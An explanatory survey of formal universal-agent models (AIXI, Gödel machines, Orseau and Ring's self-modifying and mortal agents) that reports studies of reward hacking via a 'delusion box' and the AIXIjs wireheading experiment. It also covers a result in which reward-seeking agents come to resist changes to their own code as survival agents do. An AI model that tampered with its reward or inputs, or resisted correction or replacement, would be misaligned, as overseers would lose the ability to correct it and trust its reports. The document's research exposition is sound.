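# Formal models of universal agents that can die, rewrite themselves, be copied, or be computed by their environment

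## What AIXI is and what its separation from the world leaves out

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines decision theory, which gives the best action for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies those likelihoods when the agent does not know them. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as an ideal to approximate and prove theorems about it. Their field is called universal artificial intelligence.

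AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world it acts on. Nothing in that world can edit the agent's program, delete it, duplicate it or slow it down. From 2011 onward, Laurent Orseau, Mark Ring, Tom Everitt, Hutter and a few others rewrote the definition to remove these protections one at a time. Their variants keep much of AIXI's mathematics, so it helps to start with the original equations.

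### Actions, observations and value

At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ and the environment then returns an observation oₜ. The sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂… of actions and observations so far is the interaction history h. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(o | h a) of observation o after history h and action a. Each observation may depend on any of the agent's actions so far, but not on later ones.

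*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which builds a definition of machine intelligence on this loop, illustrates it with a coin game. A player guesses how many heads two 50-cent coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The action is 0, 1 or 2, and the observation is the number of heads, along with a reward of 1 or 0. With fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a player can find out by keeping track of past results.

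In the coin game the score arrives inside the observation, as in Hutter's original definition of AIXI. Many later models instead use a utility function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the whole interaction history. Reward is the special case in which u returns the score in the latest observation. But u can also express goals that no outside signal marks. For example, it could be 1 for every history in which the agent has seen a certain door open, and 0 for the rest. Researchers used such functions for years before anyone worked out their theory in full. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tentatively claims to be the first rigorous treatment of a general class of them for AIXI.

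An agent also needs a way to weigh the near future against the distant one. The standard method multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ to the power i, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it lies 10 steps ahead and for just over 0.004 if it lies 100 steps ahead, so the agent in effect plans about 20 steps into the future. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, use a looser version, in which any discount weights γ₁, γ₂, … will do as long as they sum to 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h, is then

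V(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · Σₒ ν(o | h a) · [ γₜ u(h a o) + V(π, h a o) ]

The bracket contains the discounted utility of the history up to and including this step, plus the value of everything that follows. The inner sum averages the bracket over the observations the environment might return, and the outer sum averages over the actions the agent might take. The definition is recursive because V appears on both sides. The same π also appears on both sides, and several of the later models change this.

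A playground slide, another example from *Universal Intelligence*, shows what the second term in the bracket does. At step k the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 2^−(k+4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it always slides down on the next step, and sliding at step k gives a reward of 2^−k. The rewards shrink with k because they include the discount. Over the first two steps, resting twice gives 1/32 + 1/64, about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 1/4. An agent that considered only the next reward would never climb, because resting always gives more on that step.

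### AIMU, the universal mixture and AIXI

For an agent that already knows the true environment μ, acting well is a matter of search. It picks the action with the highest value on the assumption that it will also pick the best action at every later step:

Vmax(h) = maxₐ Σₒ μ(o | h a) · [ γₜ u(h a o) + Vmax(h a o) ]

This agent is AIMU, often written AIμ. It has nothing to learn.

AIXI does not know μ, and Hutter put a weighted sum of all computable environments in its place. The weight of an environment ν is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. The universal mixture ξ is

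ξ(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · ν(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ)

and AIXI is the agent that results when ξ replaces μ in the formula for AIMU.

AIXI has no separate learning rule. Let ν(h) be the probability that ν assigns to the observations in h, given the actions in h. By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν after history h is 2^−K(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h). *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that, for deterministic programs, this update eliminates a program as soon as its output disagrees with the history. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs to the environment, not as evidence about it, so actions alone do not change the weights.

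Suppose only two environments are possible. A has a 2-bit program and so a weight of 1/4, and B has a 3-bit program and so a weight of 1/8. The agent can go left or right, and each observation is just a reward of 1 or 0. In A, the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. In B, it is 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right. The agent acts twice, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2.

Environment A has twice B's weight, so the agent starts with probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 · 0.1, about 0.57, and going right does so with probability 0.43. Counting the second step as well, left has a value of 0.65 and right 0.58, so the agent goes left. Suppose the reward is 0. This outcome has probability 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, so the weights become 1/4 · 0.2 = 0.05 for A and 1/8 · 0.9 = 0.1125 for B, a ratio of 4 to 9. The probability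 of A falls from 0.67 to 0.31. Left would now give a reward of 1 with probability 0.32 and right with probability 0.68, so the agent goes right. If the first reward had been 1, the ratio would have been 16 to 1 in favour of A, and the agent would have gone left again. AIMU in environment B would have gone right both times.

### Legg's intelligence measure

Shane Legg, in work that led to a doctoral thesis in 2008, used the same formula to grade agents. Instead of searching for the policy with the highest value, take any policy and compute the value it has at the start, before anything has happened:

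Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · V_ν(π)

Here V_ν(π) is the value of π in environment ν. Legg's version restricts the sum to environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so it needs no separate discounting. In the two-environment example, three policies score as follows.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right if the first reward was 0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.243 |
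| Always left | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.213 |
| Always right | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.163 |

The policy that learns has the highest score, although it is best in neither environment. In the full sum, AIXI has the highest score by construction. *Universal Intelligence* applies the measure informally to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which performs very well in one rather complex environment and is useless in nearly all others. Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

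*Universal Intelligence* states that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any single environment where a general agent can do so, but later results narrowed that claim. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, but that can be enough to do lasting harm to AIXI's performance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes initial weights that make AIXI follow a given policy forever, even where a better one exists, provided that the given policy earns more than a very small amount of reward.

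### Why the mixture is a semimeasure

Under the universal mixture, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few observations and then never print another. No general procedure can identify these programs in advance, so Hutter's class of environments includes them. For example, a program that returns 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/4 counts as an environment. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a semimeasure. In a semimeasure, every sequence is at least as probable as all its one-step continuations combined, whereas in an ordinary probability measure the two are equal.

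One could try to remove the programs that stop. For the simpler setting of sequence prediction, Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can then approach the mixture's predictions ever more closely, even with unlimited time, although a program can do this for the original mixture.

Keeping these programs forces a choice about how to define the value function. In the recursive formula above, the missing probability adds nothing to the sum. Hutter's earlier definition for an infinite future added up rewards over longer and longer complete histories and took the limit, which counts only the futures that never end. Leike and Hutter show the difference with an example. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a tiny reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The recursive definition favours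 α. The older definition gives α a value of 0 because no infinite history follows it, so the agent chooses β. The two definitions agree whenever the environment is a true measure, so the choice matters for AIXI but not for AIMU. It also matters in work such as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying.

### What the formula has no place for

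*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for observations. Everything else is stored on "mutually inaccessible work tapes". This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not think the game is simulating him.

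The value formula cannot represent a change to the agent's code. The environment's only output is the observation o, which lengthens the history but does not change the policy π. If an accident at step 10 rewrote the agent's program, the right-hand side would need a different policy from step 11 on, and the formula has no symbol for one. The separation also limits how the agent can affect the environment. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) gives the exact condition, which is that the environment's output cannot depend on the agent's policy once the past and the present action are fixed. An environment can therefore punish AIXI for what it does, but it cannot read AIXI's program and punish it for what it would have done.

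The formula also cannot express the agent's deletion. It uses the same maximization to choose a next action after every possible history. The nearest thing to death in the formula is an environment that stops returning observations, but in that case the environment has ended and the agent's program is intact.

Copying raises a different difficulty because the value function V follows a single history. If a machine duplicated the agent and put the duplicates in two rooms, there would be two histories, and V has no rule for whose future counts. The mixture also contains no environment with an exact duplicate of AIXI inside, because AIXI is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then another program could run it as a subroutine and act as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the computed action, and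 reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. That environment has some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI comes to predict correctly that taking the computed actions brings no reward, so the value it expects eventually falls below w. But deviating would be worth at least w, and AIXI by definition takes the action with the highest value, so no such program exists.

The last omission is the time and energy that computation takes. AIXI does all its maximizing and summing between one observation and the next action, while no time passes in the environment. Orseau and Ring point out that a real machine built to the definition would compute forever and never act. Hutter dealt with part of this problem in AIXItl, a variant that considers only programs of at most l bits, gives each at most t units of time per step, and needs computation time on the order of t · 2^l. AIXItl is computable,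 but its computation still happens outside the environment, so it drains no battery and gives no opponent time to move.

Critics object that all this makes AIXI a poor model of any agent that someone might build. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a physical agent as smaller than its environment, made of the same kind of parts, and without a clean channel between itself and the rest. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender, raises the practical worry that an AIXI-like robot could learn to predict every reading from a sensor aimed at its own memory chips and still lack any hypothesis in which damage to those chips changes its later choices. The defender replies that a learner can pick up much of this from its observations. Trainers could lower the reward as the robot nears a cliff, or stick a magnet to one of its fuses and let it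 discover that its right arm slows down. The reply seems sound for harm the agent survives, since the mixture includes every computable pattern that links actions to later observations. It is much weaker for a first fatal accident, which leaves the agent no later observation to learn from. In 2012, Hutter listed as an open question whether an agent can learn self-preservation or must have part of it built in.

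## 2011: agents that can rewrite their code, falsify their inputs or be deleted

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a machine that can rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the change will help. In 2011 Orseau and Ring studied self-modification within Hutter's framework. They first let an AIXI-like agent edit its own code, then let the environment read that code, and finally let the environment overwrite it. They also gave the agent a device for falsifying its own observations. They argued that, with this device, a reward-seeking agent can end up behaving exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

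### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine has a single life of T steps. On each step its hardware carries out one elementary operation, which may change the machine's memory. The memory holds a program p with two parts. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment, and any standard learning algorithm will do for it. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. In the typical case, utility is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

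u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here t is the current step. The machine's computation takes up some of these steps, so a slow proof search can reduce its reward.

The proof searcher generates candidate programs, each paired with an attempted proof. It looks for a proof of the target theorem, which is that running the candidate now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher.

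Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem implies that this rule won't make the machine accept a small improvement when a much larger one is a few steps away. Leaving p unchanged keeps the proof searcher running, so the value of that option already includes every better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a candidate rewrite would bring in 110 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life and would end the search. If the unmodified machine would soon find a rewrite worth 130, then leaving p unchanged is worth almost 130. The target theorem is therefore false for the first candidate, and a sound proof searcher will never prove it. The Global Optimality Theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, and "optimal" here means optimal relative to those axioms and the initial searcher.

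The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, rather than going through proofs in order of length. It divides its time among them according to a probability P(w) that the designer assigns to each program w. In phase i, it runs every program with P(w) of at least 2^−i for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. If some unknown program could write the required proof quickly, this method finds the proof in at most a constant multiple of that program's running time. The constant can be enormous, but the searcher is part of p, so the machine may find a proof that it should replace the searcher with a faster one.

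The machine can make an improvement only if it can prove that it is one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine can never justify certain helpful rewrites, however long it searches. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. How much this matters depends on the task. In Schmidhuber's easy case, the machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in a world where pressing a lever repeatedly gives the maximum reward. AIXItl begins with a very long set-up phase that earns no reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should break off that phase and start pressing the lever. Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, if the fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30, a machine may be able to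 prove that it should leave for the supermarket now and work out the best route later.

The rule partly protects the machine's goal, since the machine can adopt a new utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. But the rule does not protect the machine's intelligence, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments a machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". If all reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that software only slows it down.

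### Four agents that can edit their own code

Orseau and Ring's two papers are the first two in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), conference proceedings edited by Schmidhuber, Kristinn Thórisson and Moshe Looks. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* deals with agents that edit their own code, and with environments that can read that code. The companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, adds false observations and environments that can overwrite the code. Both papers present their results as numbered statements and support most of them with what Orseau and Ring call "arguments", because full proofs would have needed much more formalism and space. Bill Hibbard, whose *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) responds to the companion paper, remarks that its arguments are formal in style but not complete proofs.

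The papers compare four agents that all choose actions as AIXI does. Each possible environment is a deterministic program q with a weight ρ(q), and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history h. The agents differ in their utility function u and their horizon function w(t, k), which is the weight an agent deciding at step t gives to utility at step k.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w(t, k) |
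|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the agent's observations meet its goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k), so each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

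The reinforcement-learning agent is AIXI when it uses the weights of the universal mixture. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, so it has nothing to gain after that. The prediction-seeking agent always predicts the most probable observation under ρ.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises whenever an observation rules out environments, because ruling them out makes ρ(h) smaller. Suppose three environments remain, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent can press one of two buttons. After the first button, all three environments return the observation 0. After the second, the environment with weight 0.6 returns 0 and the other two return 1. The prediction-seeking agent presses the first button because its prediction is then certain to be right, whereas with the second it would be right only 60% of the time. The knowledge-seeking agent, if it looks one step ahead,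 presses the second button. The first would leave ρ(h) at 1, while the second reduces it to 0.6 with probability 0.6 and to 0.4 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.52. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no external rewards. Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, for a class of horizon functions, it explores its world optimally in the long run.

To let the agents edit their code, Orseau and Ring split each one into two parts. One part is the code c, a text that exists in the real world and can change. The other is an oracle that runs the code instantly, however much computation it requires. On each step the code outputs a pair (a, c), an ordinary action together with the code that the oracle will run on the next step. The value of a pair is

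V(h, (a, c)) = Σₒ ρ(o | h a) · [ w(t, |h′|) u(h′) + V(h′, c(h′)) ]

where h′ is the history h a o and |h′| is its length. The agent's initial code chooses the pair with the highest value. In the formula for AIXI, the same policy appears on both sides. Here the right-hand side contains c(h′), which is whatever the new code would do after h′. But ρ, u and w still belong to the code that is making the choice. A reward-seeking agent that considers turning itself into a chess player therefore counts the reward that the chess player would earn and ignores the games it would win.

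Orseau and Ring conclude that self-modification does not harm this agent. If a successor would choose badly by the agent's present standard, the formula gives it a low value and the agent does not adopt it. If some program within the permitted length would do better than the agent's current one, the agent can work out what that program would do and take the same action, so it may never need to change its code. A Gödel machine in the same situation would often have a reason to rewrite itself, because a faster program leaves it more time, but this agent gains nothing from speed because its oracle computes instantly.

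### The Simpleton Gambit

The next change was to send the whole pair (a, c) to the environment, so the agent's observations can depend on its new code. The formula has the same form, but imitation can no longer replace self-modification. An agent can still copy the actions of a simpler program, but an environment that reads code can tell the two apart and reward only the simpler one.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the problem with a thought experiment they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone. The operation also has a small chance of going wrong. In the model, it replaces the agent's code with a program that always outputs action 0. If the offer is genuine, the environment reads the new code and delivers the promised happiness.

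A reinforcement-learning agent that already knows its environment, like AIMU, accepts exactly when the offer is genuine. A learning agent has to weigh the odds. Let p be the probability it gives to the environment in which the offer is genuine and acceptance brings a reward of 1 on every later step. Let r be the average reward it would get in that environment if it refused. Over m steps, accepting is worth at least m · p, even if it earns nothing in all other environments. Refusing is worth at most m · r · p + m · (1 − p), which allows for a perfect reward of 1 in all the others. The agent therefore accepts if

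p > r · p + (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1/(2 − r). For an agent that would otherwise average 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. For one that would average 0.9, it is about 0.91, because there is little left to gain.

Orseau and Ring say little about how p could get that high. They assume that the agent "understands the proposal", meaning that p is already large enough. The agent cannot try the operation first and learn from the result, so its confidence has to come from its initial weights and from indirect evidence, such as the scientist's record of telling the truth.

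Each of the other agents gets an offer that suits its utility function. The environment lets the goal-seeking agent reach its goal only after the operation. The learning agent first tries other ways to reach its goal. Each failure rules out environments in which that way would have worked, and the agent accepts once the genuine offer has more than half of the remaining weight. This holds only for some goals, since no such environment may exist for others.

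The knowledge-seeking agent also accepts the operation if its environment produces highly complex observations afterward and very simple ones otherwise. If the agent refuses for a long time, it learns nearly everything it can from the simple observations. Eventually ρ(h) can fall by more than some small amount ε only if the agent modifies itself, so it accepts.

Orseau and Ring could not settle what a learning prediction-seeking agent would do. Its environment is easy to predict after the operation and very complex without it. A version of the agent that knows the true environment accepts at once, though it must still predict with ρ to have anything to gain. But a learning agent makes only about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it predicts its environment q well. If q has a weight of 2^−100, that is about 100 mistakes. To be confident that the offer is genuine, the agent must already know a good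 deal about its environment, and by then it may be predicting too well to gain much from the operation.

Only the survival agent certainly refuses the gambit. Orseau and Ring define its utility as 1 on every step where its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. No environment can offer it the gambit, because changing its code would reduce its utility to 0. According to a summary on LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* page, a utility-maximizing agent would accept. That claim is broader than the paper's results, since the survival agent maximizes utility and refuses.

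The gambit also undermines the usual test of whether an agent learns well, which compares the learner's choices with those AIMU would make after the same history. The learner counts as optimal in the long run if the fraction of mistakes goes to zero. An agent that turns itself into a simpleton on its first step passes this test, because AIMU, made to follow the same history, becomes a simpleton too and always chooses the same action from then on. Orseau and Ring tried a different comparison, in which AIMU takes the same actions but keeps its code when the learner changes its own. No reinforcement-learning agent can be optimal in every environment by this standard, because an agent that always refuses the gambit falls short wherever the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts falls short wherever it is a trick. They found no definition of optimality that avoided problems of this kind.

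### The delusion box

A robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything may end up driving in circles. Ring and Orseau give this example and expect a capable agent to find more direct shortcuts, because it will have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings and so over its own inputs. They represent all such shortcuts with one device, the delusion box.

The box sits between the agent and an inner environment, which stands for the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. When the inner environment returns an observation, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives only the result. At the start, d passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to d, and for now no one can change the agent's code.

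**Statement 1: the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box.** Reward is part of the observation, so a one-line program can replace every reward with 1. Let P(DB) be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and let r be its expected reward if it has a box but does not use it. Per step, using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 1. Not using it is worth at most P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, which assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is better once

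P(DB) > P(DB) · r + 1 − P(DB)

Adding P(DB) to both sides and subtracting P(DB) · r gives P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1, or P(DB) > 1/(2 − r), which is the same threshold as for the gambit. The threshold is 1/2 for an agent that would otherwise earn nothing, 2/3 at r = 0.5 and about 0.95 at r = 0.95.

These numbers are upper limits, and an agent may well start using the box much sooner. If honest behaviour also earned an average of r in worlds without a box, the agent would switch as soon as P(DB) exceeded r. At r = 0.1, the threshold would be 10% instead of 53%. A mistake also does less harm here than in the gambit, because the agent's code is intact and it can go back to honest behaviour. As with the gambit, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument needs. They add that a Gödel machine's demand for proof would not stop it from using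 the box, which makes sense because its utility is also expected reward, and the box increases that reward.

**Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent uses the box.** This agent's goal is a condition on its observations, so false observations can satisfy it. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal has n steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps. Each step halves the value, so using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−n and working without it is worth 2^−l. The agent therefore uses the box if P(DB) > 2^(n−l). If the box can display success after 1 step and working without it takes 10, the threshold is 2^−9, or about 0.2%. In the corresponding argument for the reinforcement-learning agent, the threshold never falls below 50%. The goal-seeking agent's threshold can be much lower because it discounts so steeply that even a small chance of immediate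 success is worth more than certain success nine steps later.

**Statement 3: the prediction-seeking agent uses the box.** It can program the box to output a constant, which is easy to predict. The agent makes fewer mistakes before recognizing that it has a box than it would before identifying its exact environment, because all the environments with a box together have more weight than the true environment alone. If the environments with a box have a total weight of 2^−10 and the true one has a weight of 2^−200, the agent makes about 10 mistakes before it becomes confident that it has a box, and would make about 200 before it could predict the inner environment. After about 10 mistakes, it therefore uses the box and no longer observes the rest of the world.

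**Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box.** The agent wrote the program in the box, so the program's output cannot help the agent tell one environment with a box from another. While the agent looks only at the box, ρ(h) cannot fall below the total weight of all environments with a box. Observations from the inner environment can bring ρ(h) down much further, toward the weight of the true environment alone, so the agent leaves the box off.

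Statement 4 covers only a version of the agent that knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly but give no separate argument. Hibbard also explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the result holds if programs in the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability, for instance because they are deterministic. If the box had a source of true randomness, its observations could keep contradicting the agent's predictions forever. Each contradiction would rule out more programs and reduce ρ(h) without telling the agent anything about the world.

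The box resembles a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats neglected food to stimulate their own pleasure centres. AI researchers now call it wireheading when an agent gets its reward by tampering with the mechanism that delivers it. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the analogy exact for the reinforcement-learning agent. He sees the box as a natural extension of the idea for the other agents, which have no reward signal. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to drug addiction. They point out that the reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can go on seeing and reasoning as clearly as before, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which leaves them blind to the world. They think these agents are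 closer to the human case.

### A test with a practical approximation

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, tested the idea with AIXIjs, a simulator that Aslanides and colleagues had described in 2017. It runs an approximation of AIXI that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of searching through all of them. The agent moves around a square grid, between 7 and 20 tiles on each side. The grid contains walls that reduce the agent's reward and a dispenser that gives reward with some fixed probability. The agent knows the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location. Majha and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on this kind of wireheading, a demonstration that came with AIXIjs.

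In that demonstration, the grid contains one blue tile. If the agent steps on it, every later reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript can reliably handle, about 10^16. Majha and colleagues reproduced the demonstration and added three variants. In the first, the tile changes the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward. In the second, it replaces all later observations with a view of reward dispensers on every side. In the third, it alters the agent's observation function so that every location looks like a dispenser. The agent went to the blue tile in all four cases. Agents that planned far enough ahead did so consistently, but those with too little computing power sometimes did not.

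Their causal diagrams show when an agent has a reason to falsify what it sees. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, false observations don't increase it, and the agent tampers only with the reward. If the reward depends on observations, the agent also gains by corrupting them. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt gets more reward by closing its eyes. Basing reward on the robot's beliefs about the room would remove this incentive, but a robot that could edit its own memory might then change the beliefs. Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which score the agent's model of the world, are an early attempt at a remedy.

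The experiment confirms that a planner with limited computing power finds such a shortcut when one is within reach, but it tests much less than Ring and Orseau's argument covers. The blue tile makes one fixed change, while the delusion box runs any program the agent writes for it. The agent also already knows the layout, including the tile, so the result does not show how an agent would come to suspect that it had such a device. Nor does the experiment test the close decisions that the threshold 1/(2 − r) describes, because the reward on offer was 10^16 units.

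### When the environment can overwrite the code

So far an agent that uses the box has nothing to lose, because nothing can change its code against its will. Ring and Orseau next put the code inside the inner environment. The agent's action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next code. The environment can accept the proposal or ignore it. It returns an observation o″ together with the code c that will run on the next step. The value formula becomes

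V(h, a) = Σ_(o″,c) ρ(o″, c | h a) · [ w(t, |h′|) u(h′) + V(h′, c(h′)) ]

The agent chose c in the earlier formula, but here the environment supplies it, and the agent can only predict it and try to influence it. This makes the agent mortal in Ring and Orseau's sense, because its code may change so that it no longer pursues its utility. An oracle outside the world still runs the code, an assumption that Orseau and Ring dropped in 2012.

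The survival agent was safe when the environment could only read its code, but now it has to plan. Understanding its environment better helps it avoid danger, so it has some reason to explore. According to Statement 5, it still stops exploring in some environments. For example, an environment might offer two actions, where action 1 keeps the agent's code safe and action 0 makes the environment delete the code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent has seen enough of this, it never takes action 0 again, because action 1 already gives it the highest possible utility on every step. If the environment changes completely after the agent's last use of action 0, that action might become harmless or even useful for survival, and the agent would never find out. Orseau had used the same type of argument in 2010 to show that AIXI can stop exploring too early.

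Statement 6 is the result about reward and survival. It applies to a special case with these conditions:

- The agent's code can be only one of two programs, its original code or a simpleton.
- The simpleton always takes action 0, and it sets the box to output 0, so its reward is always 0.
- The agent can falsify its reward without losing information, because the rest of its observation has room for everything the inner environment returns, including the true reward.
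- The agent is optimal, which means that it already knows its environment, and it has the same horizon function as the survival agent.

Under these conditions the agent's reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. If the code is intact, the optimal agent sets the box to output a reward of 1, since any lower reward would be suboptimal. If the code has changed, the agent must be the simpleton, and the reward is 0. The agent therefore has the same utility as the survival agent on every step, and since both have the same horizon, they behave in the same way. Once the box is switched on, the reward-seeking agent only has to prevent changes to its code.

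The result depends heavily on the restriction to two programs. If the environment could also replace the agent with a different program that sets the box to 1, the reward would stay at 1 after the change, so the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to resist the replacement, but the survival agent would resist it. The result also depends on the condition on information. If the agent had to cover up part of its view of the world to falsify its reward, it might miss a threat to its code, and it would have to choose between reward now and safety later. Ring and Orseau believe that the special case has a more general meaning and that agents in the real world can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will come to behave like the optimal one. Statement 5 weakens this assumption, because it shows that a learning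 survival agent can give up exploring before it knows which actions are safe.

The prediction-seeking agent has a similar special case. Here the simpleton leaves the box set to pass on the inner environment's hard-to-predict observations unchanged. An agent with intact code can use the box to make perfect predictions forever, so it too has a strong reason to protect its code. But the box hides the inner environment, where the threats are, so the agent must either accept prediction errors to gather information or predict perfectly without seeing the threats. The goal-seeking agent faces the same conflict, and the outcome depends on its goal. It may look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before switching on the box. Or it may pursue its goal in the inner environment without the box, unless that is too dangerous.

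Statement 7 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. To make the argument clearer, Ring and Orseau use a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If an agent whose code has been modified receives only predictable observations, then this agent must keep its code intact to be surprised. Intact code is not enough, however, because the agent still has to find something it cannot predict. It tries to stay alive in order to keep learning, and it may be more cautious than an agent that cannot die.

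Ring and Orseau conclude from this that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, they argue only that such an agent pursues its intended goal instead of a counterfeit, and they do not show that anyone would want an agent with that goal. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialized, and that designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many different purposes. The agent is also vulnerable to pressure from its environment. In the Simpleton Gambit, it gives up its intelligence for a richer stream of observations, even though it will no longer be able to make sense of them.

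## 2012: agents whose memory and computation belong to the environment

In the 2011 models, the environment could overwrite an agent's code, but the agent kept a perfect record of its past and a computer outside the world still ran the code. Orseau and Ring dropped both protections in two papers for a conference in Oxford in December 2012. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment alter the record but not the code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the companion paper, puts the code, the memory and the computation in the environment. Its value function is shorter than AIXI's and has no symbol for an action.

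### Counterfeit memories

AIXI bases every choice on its whole interaction history, so anyone who could edit that history could steer the agent without changing its code or its goal. To model this, Orseau and Ring make the environment's output at each step the agent's entire next memory. The environment can keep the record accurate by appending the latest action and observation to the old memory, or it can return anything else, including a long record of events that never happened. At first, the agent treats whatever is in its memory as the true history and chooses as AIXI would.

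With unlimited computing power, an agent can catch some forgeries by working out what its policy would have done at each point in the recorded history and comparing that with the recorded actions. If the policy always begins by going left and the record begins with a step to the right, the record is false. Orseau and Ring prove that this check can fail even when the history is long and the agent's behaviour is complex. Suppose the environment adds ten honest entries to the memory, then deletes the last five and changes the observation in the last entry that remains. Every recorded action still matches the policy, because each one depended only on earlier observations, and the false observation comes after all of them. The environment can repeat this forever. After 1,000 steps the agent has a consistent memory of about 500 entries, and the environment has tampered with it about 100 times.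 The environment has also interacted with the agent during steps the agent no longer remembers, so it may learn more about the agent than the agent can detect.

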